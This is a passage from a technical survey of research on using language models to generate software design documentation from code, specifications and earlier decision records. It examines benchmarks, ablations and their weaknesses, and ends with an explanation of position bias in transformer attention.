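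*Supporting Software Maintenance with Dynamically Generated Document Hierarchies* (Dearstyne, Rodriguez and Cleland-Huang, 2024) presents HGEN, which predates CodeWiki. HGEN has Claude 2.0 summarise each source file, then groups similar summaries and writes a document for each group. It repeats the process with those documents to produce the next layer. The paper compares HGEN with a simpler method that gave the same model the same summaries without the grouping and later refinement. An expert on each of three projects listed the concepts in the project's hand-written documentation and checked how many each method had covered. HGEN covered 87.5%, 84.4% and 100% of the concepts, while the simpler method covered 6.3%, 37.8% and 50%.

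Both methods started from the same facts, so the difference came from how they organised the work. Part of it was probably due to length, since HGEN wrote 47 functional requirements for the second project and the simpler method only 9, and longer documentation is more likely to mention a given concept. The experts also rated HGEN's documents as more useful than the hand-written ones (4.14 against 3.51 out of 5), although two of the three preferred their own documents because these matched how they thought about the system. Claude 2.0 is obsolete, but CodeWiki and newer tools still build their documents from the bottom up.

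### CodeWikiBench: scoring against the official documentation

To test CodeWiki, Hoang and colleagues created CodeWikiBench. For each open-source project, models read the official documentation and turn it into a tree of requirements with weights for importance. Three judge models then look for each of the lowest-level requirements in the generated pages and vote 1 if the pages cover it adequately and 0 if they don't. A requirement's score is the average vote, and each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

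$$S(n) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, S(c_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ are the items below branch $n$ and $w_i$ are their weights. Suppose a branch on Tidetable's public interface has two requirements. "Explains how clients identify themselves" has weight 2 and gets two votes out of three. "Lists the error fields" has weight 1 and gets all three. The branch scores $(2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \times 1)/3 \approx 0.78$.

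The table compares CodeWiki, using Claude Sonnet 4, with DeepWiki, a commercial service from Cognition that generates a wiki for a repository. DeepWiki's workings aren't public, so researchers can compare only the finished pages.

| Project | Language | Lines of code | DeepWiki (%) | CodeWiki (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Python | 229,909 | 73.04 | 82.45 |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 124,576 | 68.51 | 71.96 |
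| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 136,302 | 64.46 | 83.00 |
| ML-Agents | C# | 86,106 | 74.80 | 79.78 |
| Logstash | Java | 117,485 | 54.80 | 57.90 |
| Wazuh | C | 1,446,730 | 68.68 | 64.17 |
| Electron | C++ | 184,234 | 44.10 | 42.30 |
| Average | | | 64.06 | 68.79 |

CodeWiki's lead of 4.73 points over DeepWiki falls to about 2.4 points without one project, Puppeteer. On another 14 repositories, where CodeWiki ran on the open model Kimi K2, each system won seven. CodeWiki was ahead by 1.25 points on average, but only because it won by 29.53 points on Trino, a database engine with 1.5 million lines. On the other 13, it was behind by about 0.9 points on average. So the evidence that CodeWiki writes better documentation than DeepWiki is thin, though both systems produced usable scores on repositories too large for one request.

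A project's size mattered less than its programming language. Both systems did worse on Electron than on Wazuh, which has nearly eight times as much code, and CodeWiki did worse than DeepWiki on both the C and the C++ project. Hoang and colleagues blame features of those languages that are hard to analyse, such as direct handling of memory addresses.

A high score means that the pages cover what the official documentation covers, not that they are correct. The judges received the requirements and the generated pages but not the source code, so a page could get full marks for covering the right subject even if it described it wrongly. There was also no run without the repository to show how much the models already knew, and some of the official documentation was probably in their training data because these are well-known projects. The models' roles overlapped too, since Kimi K2 wrote pages,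 helped to write the requirements and served as a judge.

Wang and colleagues' SWD-Bench scores documentation by which questions can be answered from it. DeepWiki ranked lower on it than a system that described each snippet in isolation. The two benchmarks measure different things. DeepWiki's module summaries may cover most of the topics in an official manual but lack the details needed to answer a question about one feature.

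### MemDocAgent: checking new pages against earlier ones

When different agents write the pages on related modules, the pages can contradict each other. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a model to compare pairs of pages on parts of the code that depend on each other. The model found contradictions in an average of 13% of the pairs written by existing systems. The paper's own system, MemDocAgent, reduced this rate by 75.5%, to roughly 3%.

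MemDocAgent uses one agent and a shared memory of everything it has written. The order of the work is important. If Tidetable's rate limiter calls a function that reads the client's key, the agent documents that function first and the limiter afterwards. It describes a module only once all the module's parts have pages, and it leaves the repository overview until last. For each page, it goes through these steps:

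1. It looks up the pages on related code in the memory, and opens the code itself where those aren't enough.
2. It writes a draft.
3. It rates the draft for consistency with the code, completeness and helpfulness.
4. A model splits the draft into single claims. A second, much smaller model compares the claims about related code with earlier pages that scored above 0.9, and counts a claim as a conflict if none of those pages supports it.
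5. If the combined score is too low, the agent receives a list of the conflicts and revises the draft, at most twice. Then it saves the best version.

The combined score is

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s + 1 - \frac{k}{h}\right)$$

where $s$ is the agent's average rating of its own draft, $h$ is the number of claims checked and $k$ is the number of conflicts. Suppose the agent gives the page on Tidetable's rate limiter 0.90, and earlier pages fail to support 2 of its 10 claims about other parts. The score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85$, below the pass mark of 0.9, and the agent has to revise.

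This check can reject a true, new claim that contradicts nothing. While documenting the debugging tool PySnooper, the agent wrote that it is a library and not a command-line tool. The check reported a conflict with an earlier page, which said only that PySnooper offers code tracing and variable inspection. Both statements can be true. Bae and colleagues found no critical factual errors in the 29 pages they examined that never passed. Eighteen of these failed because their wording differed too much from a neighbouring page. An agent can also satisfy the check by deleting a true statement, so some useful facts may be lost.

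MemDocAgent was tested on 20 Python repositories. Another judge, this one with access to the source code, labeled each claim in the documents as consistent with the code, inconsistent or irrelevant. The judge rated 81.5% of DeepWiki's relevant claims as consistent, compared with 84.7% for CodeWiki running on GPT-5-mini and 98.3% for MemDocAgent on the same model. CodeWikiBench would have missed most of the inconsistent claims.

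The size of MemDocAgent's lead is less certain than these figures suggest. Its main score for truthfulness, which also penalises irrelevant claims, was 0.916 with the open model Qwen3-Coder. A separate comparison of small and large repositories in the same paper gives it 0.741 and 0.750 with what should be the same model. Both scores are lower than those of RepoAgent and DocAgent in that comparison. Bae and colleagues don't explain the difference.

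They also ran an experiment that didn't depend on a judge's opinion and had a proper no-context baseline. They deleted the body of a function, gave a model the function's first line and the documentation, and had it write a new body. Then they ran the project's own tests, 564 in total.

| Documentation supplied | Passed at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1 |
| The original short description by a programmer | 17.5 |
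| MemDocAgent's page on the function | 40.4 |
| The same, with the page on its module | 46.1 |
| The same, with the repository overview as well | 46.1 |

The pages Qwen3-Coder wrote clearly contained a lot of information about what the code did. The page on the module added almost six points and the overview added none, although GPT-5-mini's overview added nearly three. The comparison with the programmers' descriptions isn't quite fair, because those were only meant to be brief summaries, whereas MemDocAgent's instructions require enough detail to rebuild a working version from the documentation alone. A page that retells the code step by step would do very well on this test, but engineers reviewing a design would find it tiresome.

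Each page MemDocAgent writes depends on earlier ones, so it can't write them all at once, as CIAO does with its eight sections. With GPT-5-mini, documenting the 20 repositories took 55 hours and cost $75.25, or nearly three hours and $3.76 each. The system wrote 3,497 pages, so its task was different from CIAO's. With Qwen3-Coder, it took about 58 seconds a page on Electron, which has 9,190 functions, methods and classes. At that rate, the whole project would take around six days.

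### Structure, behaviour and rationale

Structure is largely explicit in code, so a program can find, for example, that one file imports another without understanding either file. But such a program can't identify which parts matter. *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (Hatahet, Knieke and Rausch, 2025) used a standard modelling tool to extract every class from two small C++ programs, which control a coffee machine and a dishwasher, and GPT-4o to pick out the important ones.

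For the dishwasher, the model chose all four components in the reference diagram and one that didn't belong. For the coffee machine, it found all three and added two that the researchers considered defensible. It correctly left out helper classes such as `Boiler_boilWater`. Some components had no connections in the finished diagrams because the language model relied on the modelling tool's output, and the tool had missed those links.

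Behaviour was harder. Hatahet and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code of each component and asked for a state machine, a diagram of the conditions a component can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A boiler, for example, might move from "empty" to "filling" when a valve opens. These are the results when the model also received example diagrams of other components from the same machine:

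| Component | States found | Transitions found | Transitions invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Boiler | 6 of 6 | 10 of 11 | 0 |
| Coffee machine (main part) | 16 of 16 | 14 of 26 | 3 |
| Dishwasher (main part) | 14 of 15 | 12 of 24 | 0 |

The model recognised nearly all the states, whose names mostly came straight from the code. Transitions were harder to find because the model has to work out what happens when the code runs. In the two large components, it missed about half of them. It found none of the nine transitions in which a component returns to the same state, which often involve a time limit. The researchers judged the overall logic of both large diagrams unsatisfactory.

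Example diagrams of the same dishwasher helped the model, even though the task was to describe existing code. With unrelated examples, such as a car door, it found only 8 of the 15 states.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would very probably do better on programs this small. But in the regeneration test, more than half of the attempts still failed with the best documentation. Sas and colleagues reported in October 2026 that a model judge rated recovered design documents as clear and consistent, but less reliably correct or at the right level of abstraction. They also had an agent rebuild 29 software libraries, with and without the recovered documents, and concluded that the documents contain design information that the projects' tests don't capture.

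Reading the code better would not help where the code itself does the wrong thing. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a tool called OpenWiki correctly documented code whose result depended on the order of its inputs, but the task required a result that did not. An agent that relied on the documentation reproduced the order-dependent behaviour and failed, as it did with no documentation. If Tidetable's code contained a bug that let clients exceed their limit, an accurate description of the code would present the bug as part of the design.

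An agent with access to the code may still not read the relevant part. In *DoGBench*, agents had the full repository and still wrote user documentation that experienced writers would reject. The paper linked 33.1% of the failures to agents that missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions.

The decisive evidence for a design's rationale is usually not in the code, but CIAO, MemDocAgent and HGEN all prompt the model for reasons. CIAO's documents have a rationale section, which the paper describes as inferred from visible design choices. The paper lists this section among neither the best-rated parts nor the worst. When documenting a function, MemDocAgent instructs the model to explain why the programmer made it a separate function. One function in the paper, `pairwise`, has three lines and no comments, so any explanation would be a guess. The scoring encourages such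 guesses because the helpfulness judge gives its top mark to descriptions from which a new developer would immediately understand the design rationale, without checking whether anyone on the project had that reason.

The same problem is easier to see in the user stories HGEN wrote. These follow the pattern "As a player, I want to do this, so that I can achieve that", which always requires a reason. From the code of a student's superhero game, HGEN produced a story about choosing a character's name and picture "so that I can personalize my gameplay experience". The code shows that players can choose a name, but the reason is a guess. It is harmless in this case, but it looks the same in the document as the part that came from the code.

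Records outside the source files are a better place to look for the rationale behind design decisions. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) cites research for the observation that developers often settle important design decisions in informal discussion and don't document them explicitly. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) reports moderate success with recorded code changes, and its researchers plan to add issue discussions and code reviews to find more of the rationale.

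A model can see from Tidetable's code and `deploy.yaml` that the project doesn't use Redis, but it can't see why. The files would look the same if the team had never considered Redis, had rejected it because of its price, or had removed it because nobody had time to maintain it. Someone proposing a new data store needs to know which of these happened, and only `adr-004.md` records it.

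## Adding specifications and earlier design decisions

Source code shows what a team built, while specifications and records of earlier decisions can also show what the team was asked to build, what it decided against and which limits it had to work within.

### What these documents hold that code does not

Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2025), in *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*, reproduce a real architecture decision record (ADR) from TTA Hub, a web application for the US Office of Head Start. The team needed to share data with outside systems. It chose to build a new interface rather than open up the one its own web pages already used, because the existing interface was so closely tied to those pages that it would become hard to change. The record also includes the drawback that the team has to maintain two interfaces. A model that had only the finished code would find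 two overlapping interfaces and might well propose merging them.

A specification lists requirements even if nobody has implemented them yet. If Tidetable's `api.md` required the service to tell a client over its limit when to try again, the code wouldn't reflect that requirement until someone implemented it. Constraints are often missing from code too. For example, Tidetable's source files don't show that only three people run the service.

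Earlier records also show how a team writes, including its headings, the usual length of a record and whether the team calls the users of its interface "clients" or "consumers". A model can copy these conventions even though they aren't facts about the system, which makes the experiments below hard to interpret.

### An experiment with 4,500 decision records

Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested how much earlier ADRs help a model write the next one. They collected more than 4,500 ADRs from 750 open-source repositories and put each repository's records in chronological order. For each record, they gave a model the title and told it to write the rest. The title often states the decision, as in "Use Jest as the Testing Framework" (Jest is a JavaScript testing tool), so the model mostly had to write up a decision that somebody had already made.

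The researchers compared five conditions:

- No history: the model received only the title.
- All history: it also received every earlier ADR from the repository.
- First K: it received the oldest three or five.
- Last K: it received the most recent three or five.
- Retrieved K: it received the three or five whose text was most similar to the new title, according to a small language model that turns texts into vectors.

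Four models produced more than 80,000 drafts in total, and the researchers scored each draft against the record the team had written. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with K = 3. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure shared wording, and BERTScore measures how similar tokens are in context.

| History supplied | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore F1 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.118 | 0.820 | 1,123 |
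| All | 0.076 | 0.182 | 0.842 | 710 |
| First three | 0.075 | 0.178 | 0.840 | 637 |
| Last three | 0.087 | 0.189 | 0.844 | 680 |
| Three most similar | 0.085 | 0.188 | 0.844 | 674 |
| Human records | | | | 527 |

Any history was much better than none, and how it was chosen made little difference. The increase in BERTScore looks small because this score varies little here. Without history, all four models scored between 0.815 and 0.820. BLEU more than quadrupled to 0.087, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 1.

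The next table gives figures for all four models. In each pair, the first figure is for the model without history and the second is for the model given the last three records.

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore F1 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.019 / 0.087 | 0.820 / 0.844 | 1,123 / 680 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 / 0.067 | 0.818 / 0.838 | 680 / 738 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.028 / 0.084 | 0.819 / 0.840 | 842 / 641 |
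| Gemma 3 4B | 0.025 / 0.062 | 0.815 / 0.831 | 815 / 648 |

Three of the models wrote much shorter records when given earlier ones, while Qwen3 wrote slightly longer ones. The drafts also varied more in length, as human-written records do. Without earlier records, nearly all of Gemini's drafts were long, whatever decision they recorded.

The earlier records must have changed the drafts' wording as well as their length, because length alone can't explain the higher BLEU scores. BLEU depends on the share of a draft's words that also occur in the human record. If the record has 527 tokens, a draft of 1,123 tokens can share at most 47% of its tokens with it, while a draft of 680 can share up to 78%. By this rough calculation from the averages, length alone could have raised Gemini's score by a factor of about 1.65, but the score rose by a factor of 4.5. Qwen3's BLEU doubled although its drafts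 got longer.

### Why three recent records did as well as the full history

Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to "temporal locality". They argue that most of the constraints on a new decision come from the decisions just before it, so older records add little. This is plausible when a team works through one area of a project at a time.

Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. The repositories average about six ADRs, and most have only one to four. The fourth record in a repository has only three before it, so "all history", "first three", "last three" and "three most similar" all supply the same three records. The first record has no history in any condition.

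A rough estimate shows how common this was. An earlier study of the same collection found that about half of its repositories had fewer than five records. If this also holds for the 750, and the small repositories average 2.5 records each, then the number of ADRs for which the four kinds of history were identical is about

$$375 \times 2.5 + 375 \times 4 \approx 2{,}440,$$

or a little over half of the total. Averages over the whole collection therefore understate any real difference between the strategies.

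The researchers also plotted the scores by a record's position in its repository, which avoids this problem. The scores stayed close at every position whether the model was given all earlier records, the last three or three retrieved ones. This is better evidence that a short history is enough, but fewer than 2% of the repositories have more than 25 records, so the results for later positions depend on very few projects.

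For each of the four models, the oldest three records produced between 76% and 85% of the BLEU improvement that the last three did. This is again partly because they were often the same records. It would also be expected if a model mainly needs a few samples of how the team writes, since a project's twentieth record probably still has the same headings as its second.

Retrieval made no clear difference on average. Gupta and colleagues think it helps when the relevant decision is an old one, for example when a choice about login depends on a security decision made months before. They base this on two team members' informal reading of some of the drafts, without fixed criteria.

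Suppose the Tidetable team is about to write its twelfth ADR, on rate limiting. A model given the last three records, numbers 9 to 11, would not learn from them that ADR 4 rules out a second data store. Retrieval could find ADR 4, but it searches by the new record's title. "Add rate limiting to the public interface" has little obvious connection with a record about removing Redis, whereas a search for "Store rate-limit counters" might find it.

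### Format or facts?

These scores measure how closely a draft resembles the record the team wrote. Earlier records could raise them by supplying facts, such as which database the project uses, or by showing that the team's records begin with "Status: Accepted", have three headings and end after half a page.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score means a closer match to the human record, not necessarily a better document. Some human records link to a wiki page instead of giving the reasons, so a model that writes the reasons out in full gets a low score, even if a new colleague would find its version more useful.

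To separate format from facts, a researcher could give the model ADRs from a different project. These would show what an ADR looks like but contain no facts about the project at hand. If $S$ is the average score, the benefit of a project's own history splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{other}})$$

The first difference on the right is what a model gains from seeing any ADRs at all. The second is what the project's own records add, including both the team's template and its facts. To separate the two, the other project should use the same template, and an additional condition could supply the project's facts as a plain list with no ADR formatting. Gupta and colleagues ran neither test. They mention randomly chosen records as a possible extra baseline, but random records from the same repository would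 still supply both format and facts.

The study by Dhar and colleagues comes closest. It uses ADRs from the same original collection, 4,344 after filtering, and one of its two tasks is also to write a whole record from its title. One condition adds the two most similar records from a pool of 870 that mixes all the repositories. In another, the researchers fine-tune the models on 3,040 records and then give them only the title. DRAFT, the paper's proposed method, combines the two by fine-tuning a model on requests that already contain similar records.

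Both studies tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, so its results can be put side by side:

| Supplied with the title | Study | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gupta and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.815 |
| Last three records of the same project | Gupta and colleagues | 0.062 | 0.831 |
| Nothing | Dhar and colleagues | 0.013 | 0.814 |
| Two similar records from the mixed pool | Dhar and colleagues | 0.036 | 0.822 |
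| Nothing, after fine-tuning | Dhar and colleagues | 0.062 | 0.830 |

Records from the mixed pool produced about half the gain in BERTScore that a project's own records did, and about 60% of the gain in BLEU. In the last row, a fine-tuned model that received no project documents with the request scored almost exactly the same as an ordinary model given the project's last three records. If general practice in writing ADRs is enough to reach these scores, the scores are weak evidence that a model has used any facts about the project.

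However, the two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different prompts, test records and numbers of examples. Dhar and colleagues also split the collection randomly by record rather than by repository. A test record from a project with six ADRs would on average have one other record from that project in the retrieval pool and three or four in the training data. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned a few facts about the projects it was tested on.

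The mixed pool made less difference with other models. BERTScore rose from 0.803 to 0.806 for GPT-5 and fell from 0.815 to 0.813 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed at 0.817 for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but that result is doubtful. The model's drafts averaged 500 tokens both with and without the examples, which suggests that a length limit cut many of them off.

Dhar and colleagues' other task shows the effect of format more directly. The model received the part of a record that describes the situation and had to write the decision. Human decisions have a median length of 73 tokens. Gemma 3's decisions averaged 395 tokens without examples and 79 with two examples from the mixed pool, so examples mostly from other projects were enough to bring its average close to the human median. GPT-5's decisions only shortened from 672 tokens to 605.

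Readers did not always prefer the drafts most similar to the originals. In a blind comparison of complete records, a senior architect rated 14 drafts from each method for whether they followed sound architectural principles. The drafts written with retrieved examples averaged 4.14 out of 5, and no other method averaged more than 2.14. DRAFT had the best BERTScore but wrote very short records, and two junior architects complained most often that such drafts left out the reasons. Overall, they saw little difference between the methods, while two of the paper's own researchers, who rated 64 drafts from each, slightly preferred DRAFT. The methods also ran on different models, so the ratings are better evidence of what readers want from an ADR than of which method is best.

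Ahmed and Devanbu tested whether examples from the same project improve short descriptions of code more than examples from other projects in *Few-shot training LLMs for project-specific code-summarization* (2022). They gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, ten examples of one kind or the other. Examples from the same project worked better for all eight projects and raised the average BLEU score from 21.65 to 24.37 out of 100. *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)* (2023) later used the same data but selected the examples by similarity. Examples from the same project did best for four projects, and examples from other projects did best for the other four. A well-chosen example from another project can therefore sometimes replace one from the same project, at least when the model is writing only a sentence or two about a function.

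Codex is obsolete, but newer models still benefit from a project's own examples. In *CL4SE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), project-specific context raised the BLEU score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by 14.78% on the same kind of task. The researchers describe the benefit mainly as a closer match to the project's style. They also found that a small amount of well-chosen context often worked better than a large amount. These findings may not hold for design documents, which contain far more facts about a project than a one-line summary does.

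### Does context matter more than model size?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the choice of context matters more than the size of the model. In their tests, Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters (learned weights), reached a BERTScore of 0.831 when given the last three records, while the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.820 when given only the title. This might encourage teams that have to run a small model themselves because they can't send their documents to an outside company.

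But a team choosing a model would give each candidate the same documents. Given the same three records, Gemini scored 0.844, and its lead over Gemma grew from 0.005 without records to 0.013. Gemini, the larger model, seems to have made better use of the context. The four models also come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. The researchers say a proper test would compare different sizes of the same model.

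The scores may also not reflect much of what a larger model does better. In the study by Dhar and colleagues, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had the lowest BERTScore of all the models when writing records from the title alone, behind even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Few architects would rank GPT-5 below Gemma, so it probably scored lower because its style was further from that of a typical ADR.

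Small models seem to do comparatively well on tasks with a fixed format. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single example let a model with 8 billion parameters match one with 70 billion. User stories all follow the same sentence pattern, so one example shows most of what the format requires. None of these experiments tested judgements such as weighing a new data store against three people's working hours. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how much size matters among the leading models of late 2026.

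### Design documents and the time to fix a bug

In *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation*, Mitra, Das and colleagues (2025) had five models write comments for code from nine C and C++ libraries. Every request included 30 examples of good and bad comments, and some also included passages retrieved from the library's documents. Because the examples already showed the format, the passages mainly added information.

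The researchers use "design documents" to mean user manuals and configuration guides as well as descriptions of the architecture. In one of their examples, the comment written with the documents gives the file and line where a function is defined, while the one written without them explains only what the function does.

The researchers then put a bug into each file and timed 22 computer science students as they fixed it. Each student saw only one version of each file.

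| Comments in the file | Average time to fix the bug (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.36 |
| The programmers' own | 26.36 |
| o3, from the code | 19.77 |
| o3, from the code and the documents | 17.14 |
| o4-mini, from the code | 22.18 |
| o4-mini, from the code and the documents | 18.27 |
| GPT-4o, from the code | 27.27 |
| GPT-4o, from the code and the documents | 26.26 |

The paper reports a 35% decrease in the time to fix a bug when the model has the documents. That figure compares the best model's comments with the programmers' own:

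$$\frac{26.36 - 17.14}{26.36} \approx 35\%$$

Most of that decrease comes from having o3 write comments, even without the documents. Adding the documents cut the time from 19.77 to 17.14 minutes, or about 13%. For the other models, the reduction ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini. When the students had to restore a missing function instead of fixing a bug, adding the documents cut the time by about 12% with o3.

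These gains are modest, but they are gains in how quickly people worked rather than in how closely one text resembled another. The students were beginners, so experienced engineers might gain less. The task also made accurate comments unusually useful, because the models had written them before the researchers added the bug. A comment that described the correct behaviour could lead a student straight to the line that no longer matched it.

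Adding more material didn't always help. When the researchers gave o3 a syntax tree, a detailed representation of the code's grammatical structure, along with the documents, the average time rose from 17.14 to 24 minutes. They think the tree gave the models too much information.

### Specifications at a consulting company

In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues used documents from a commercial project at Fincons, an international consulting company that was developing a product for managing the rights to films and other media. Before developers build a feature, Fincons analysts write a functional design specification that explains what it should do. The researchers chose one feature, which shows where and when a customer may distribute a film, and gave three models the two presentations and the collection of meeting minutes that the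 analysts had used.

Following the company's own process, each model summarised the material, wrote user stories, then an overview, and finally a specification for each story. The prompts contained shortened versions of the company's templates, without fields that a model couldn't know, such as the release date. The researchers ran the user-story step 30 times for each model to get a representative set of stories.

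The table compares the analysts' 19 user stories with those the models wrote. A story has a fault of form if, for example, it combines two requests. It counts as unacceptable in content if the researchers gave it the lowest mark on any of five criteria, such as whether it describes a specific feature.

| Author | User stories | Faults of form (%) | Unacceptable in content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 19 | 37 | 16 |
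| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 54 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 7 | 29 |

When given a template, the two better models made fewer mistakes of form than the analysts did, but more of their stories failed on content. There were so few stories that a difference such as 16% versus 20% amounts to one story, so only the result on form is clear.

Some of the analysts' stories had no counterpart in the output of any of the three models. Pasquale and colleagues attribute this to the presentations and minutes the models were given, which left out things the analysts knew about the product.

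The analyst who had written the original documents estimated that the drafts would save 10% to 15% of the time. She found them coherent but thought the overview read like a high-level checklist and the specifications lacked the detail developers need. This is one person's opinion, and she was comparing the drafts with her own work.

The researchers ran the tests in mid-2024, and all three models are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 could handle only about 4,000 tokens in this set-up, so the material had to be summarised first and some details may have been lost. A current model could read the presentations and minutes in full and would probably write more detailed specifications, but it still couldn't include what the analysts had never written down.

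### Composing documents from pull requests, issues and commits

Developers do write some of that knowledge down, but in scattered places. They explain a change in a pull request, argue about a problem in an issue report, or add a sentence to a commit, which is a recorded change to the code. In *DocFetch*, Venigalla and Chimalakonda (2025) built a tool that gathers this material from pull requests, issues, commits, code comments and text files.

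DocFetch works in two stages. A model first reads each source separately and extracts the information on one subject, such as errors or licences. In a second request, the model merges the five results into one document. The prompt at each stage includes one or two worked examples of the required format.

For comparison, one of the researchers wrote reference documents by hand for 18 repositories, which took about 180 hours. ROUGE-L shows how closely the extracted text matched them:

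| Subject | Pull requests | Issues | Commits | Code comments | Text files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interfaces | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Errors | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Files | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Licences | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| The project in general | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The reference for each cell in this table came from the same source as the model's text, so the score measures how well the model extracted what was there. The table doesn't show where a project keeps its knowledge, because a source with almost no information on errors could still score highly. The required format also accounts for some of the match, as it does with ADRs.

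In the merged documents, ROUGE-L fell to between 0.24 and 0.39, although BLEU for programming interfaces rose to 43%, higher than for any single source. Venigalla and Chimalakonda looked at 50 outputs and found that the model often included more than the reference did. In one case it described what a software library does, although the library appeared in the project's issues only in an error log. The researchers count this as greater depth, but the description may well have come from the model's training, in which case it adds no information about the project.

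The study had no version without the project's material, so it can't show how much the five sources contributed. It also leaves out architecture, which earlier research had listed as a separate subject and which matters most for a design document. The tool suggests that a model can collect scattered records into one text, but whether that text would improve a design is still untested.

### Requirements derived from code

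If a project has no specification, a team might ask a model to reconstruct one from the code and then supply it as context for the next design. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) describe what went wrong when they tried to generate requirements from code for research purposes.

They used GPT-5.4 mini on two applications of about 24,000 and 28,000 lines: a student project and the desktop app for the messaging service Mattermost. One agent read pieces of the code and proposed requirements. Another searched the whole code base for evidence that the application met them. Researchers with experience in the field then checked the results.

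The requirements were meant to be well written, but 24.5% had faults such as vague pronouns or untestable terms like "sufficient". The exact figure is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

The other failure matters more for design documents. As a control, the researchers also asked for some requirements that the program did not meet. When people checked these, the program already met 73.8% of them. This is probably partly because the agent that proposed requirements saw only a small, random part of the code at a time, so it could easily suggest something that another file already did. Such a list would be of little use to a reader who wants to know what remains to be built.

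Recovering requirements that a program does meet seems much easier. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026) describes a system for old financial software that achieved 93% agreement with expert-written rules on 3.4 million lines of COBOL. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* reports an average F1 score of 0.8 for user stories recovered from short C++ programs. In both cases, the code contained most of the information needed to recover the requirements.

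A specification reconstructed this way can help a model describe the current system, but it can't replace one that people wrote independently, because any mistake in the code would become a requirement.

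## Whether the position of a passage in the context matters

When a team supplies code, specifications and decision records, some of them will end up in the middle of the input. In 2023, models could be less accurate when an important fact was there. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that moving the same passage to different places in the input lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by as much as 22 percentage points. Researchers call this effect position bias. When another group ran a similar test on a much newer model in October 2026, the gap was about two points.

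### How a transformer reads its input

Today's leading language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector. The layer first computes three further vectors for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ then determines how much of token $j$'s value goes into the update for token $i$:

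$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $z_i$ is the resulting mixture of values. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. This operation is called a softmax.

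Suppose a model writing about Tidetable has reached "The counters go in" and, for simplicity, can draw on only three earlier tokens: "PostgreSQL", "and" and "balancer". If their scores (the numbers inside the exponentials) are 2, 0 and 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so about two thirds of the mixture comes from "PostgreSQL". A real layer does this over every token so far, with many sets of queries and keys at once.

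The sums run only over tokens up to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that a token can receive information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. Apart from the mask, the formula has no term for position, so one might expect a relevant passage to count equally wherever it is.

### Why the beginning and the end can have an advantage

With more than one layer, the causal mask gives more weight to the beginning of the context. Suppose each of four tokens gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token, as happens on average in an untrained network. After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mixture of all four tokens. The second layer mixes the vectors from the first, and the first token is in all of them, while the fourth is in only one. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last token's vector, from which the model predicts the next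 token.

| Network | Token 1 (%) | Token 2 (%) | Token 3 (%) | Token 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

Standard transformers also have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. In the last row, the old vector and the new mixture count equally, so the last token keeps much of its own content. The two middle tokens now contribute least, which gives the row a slight U-shape.

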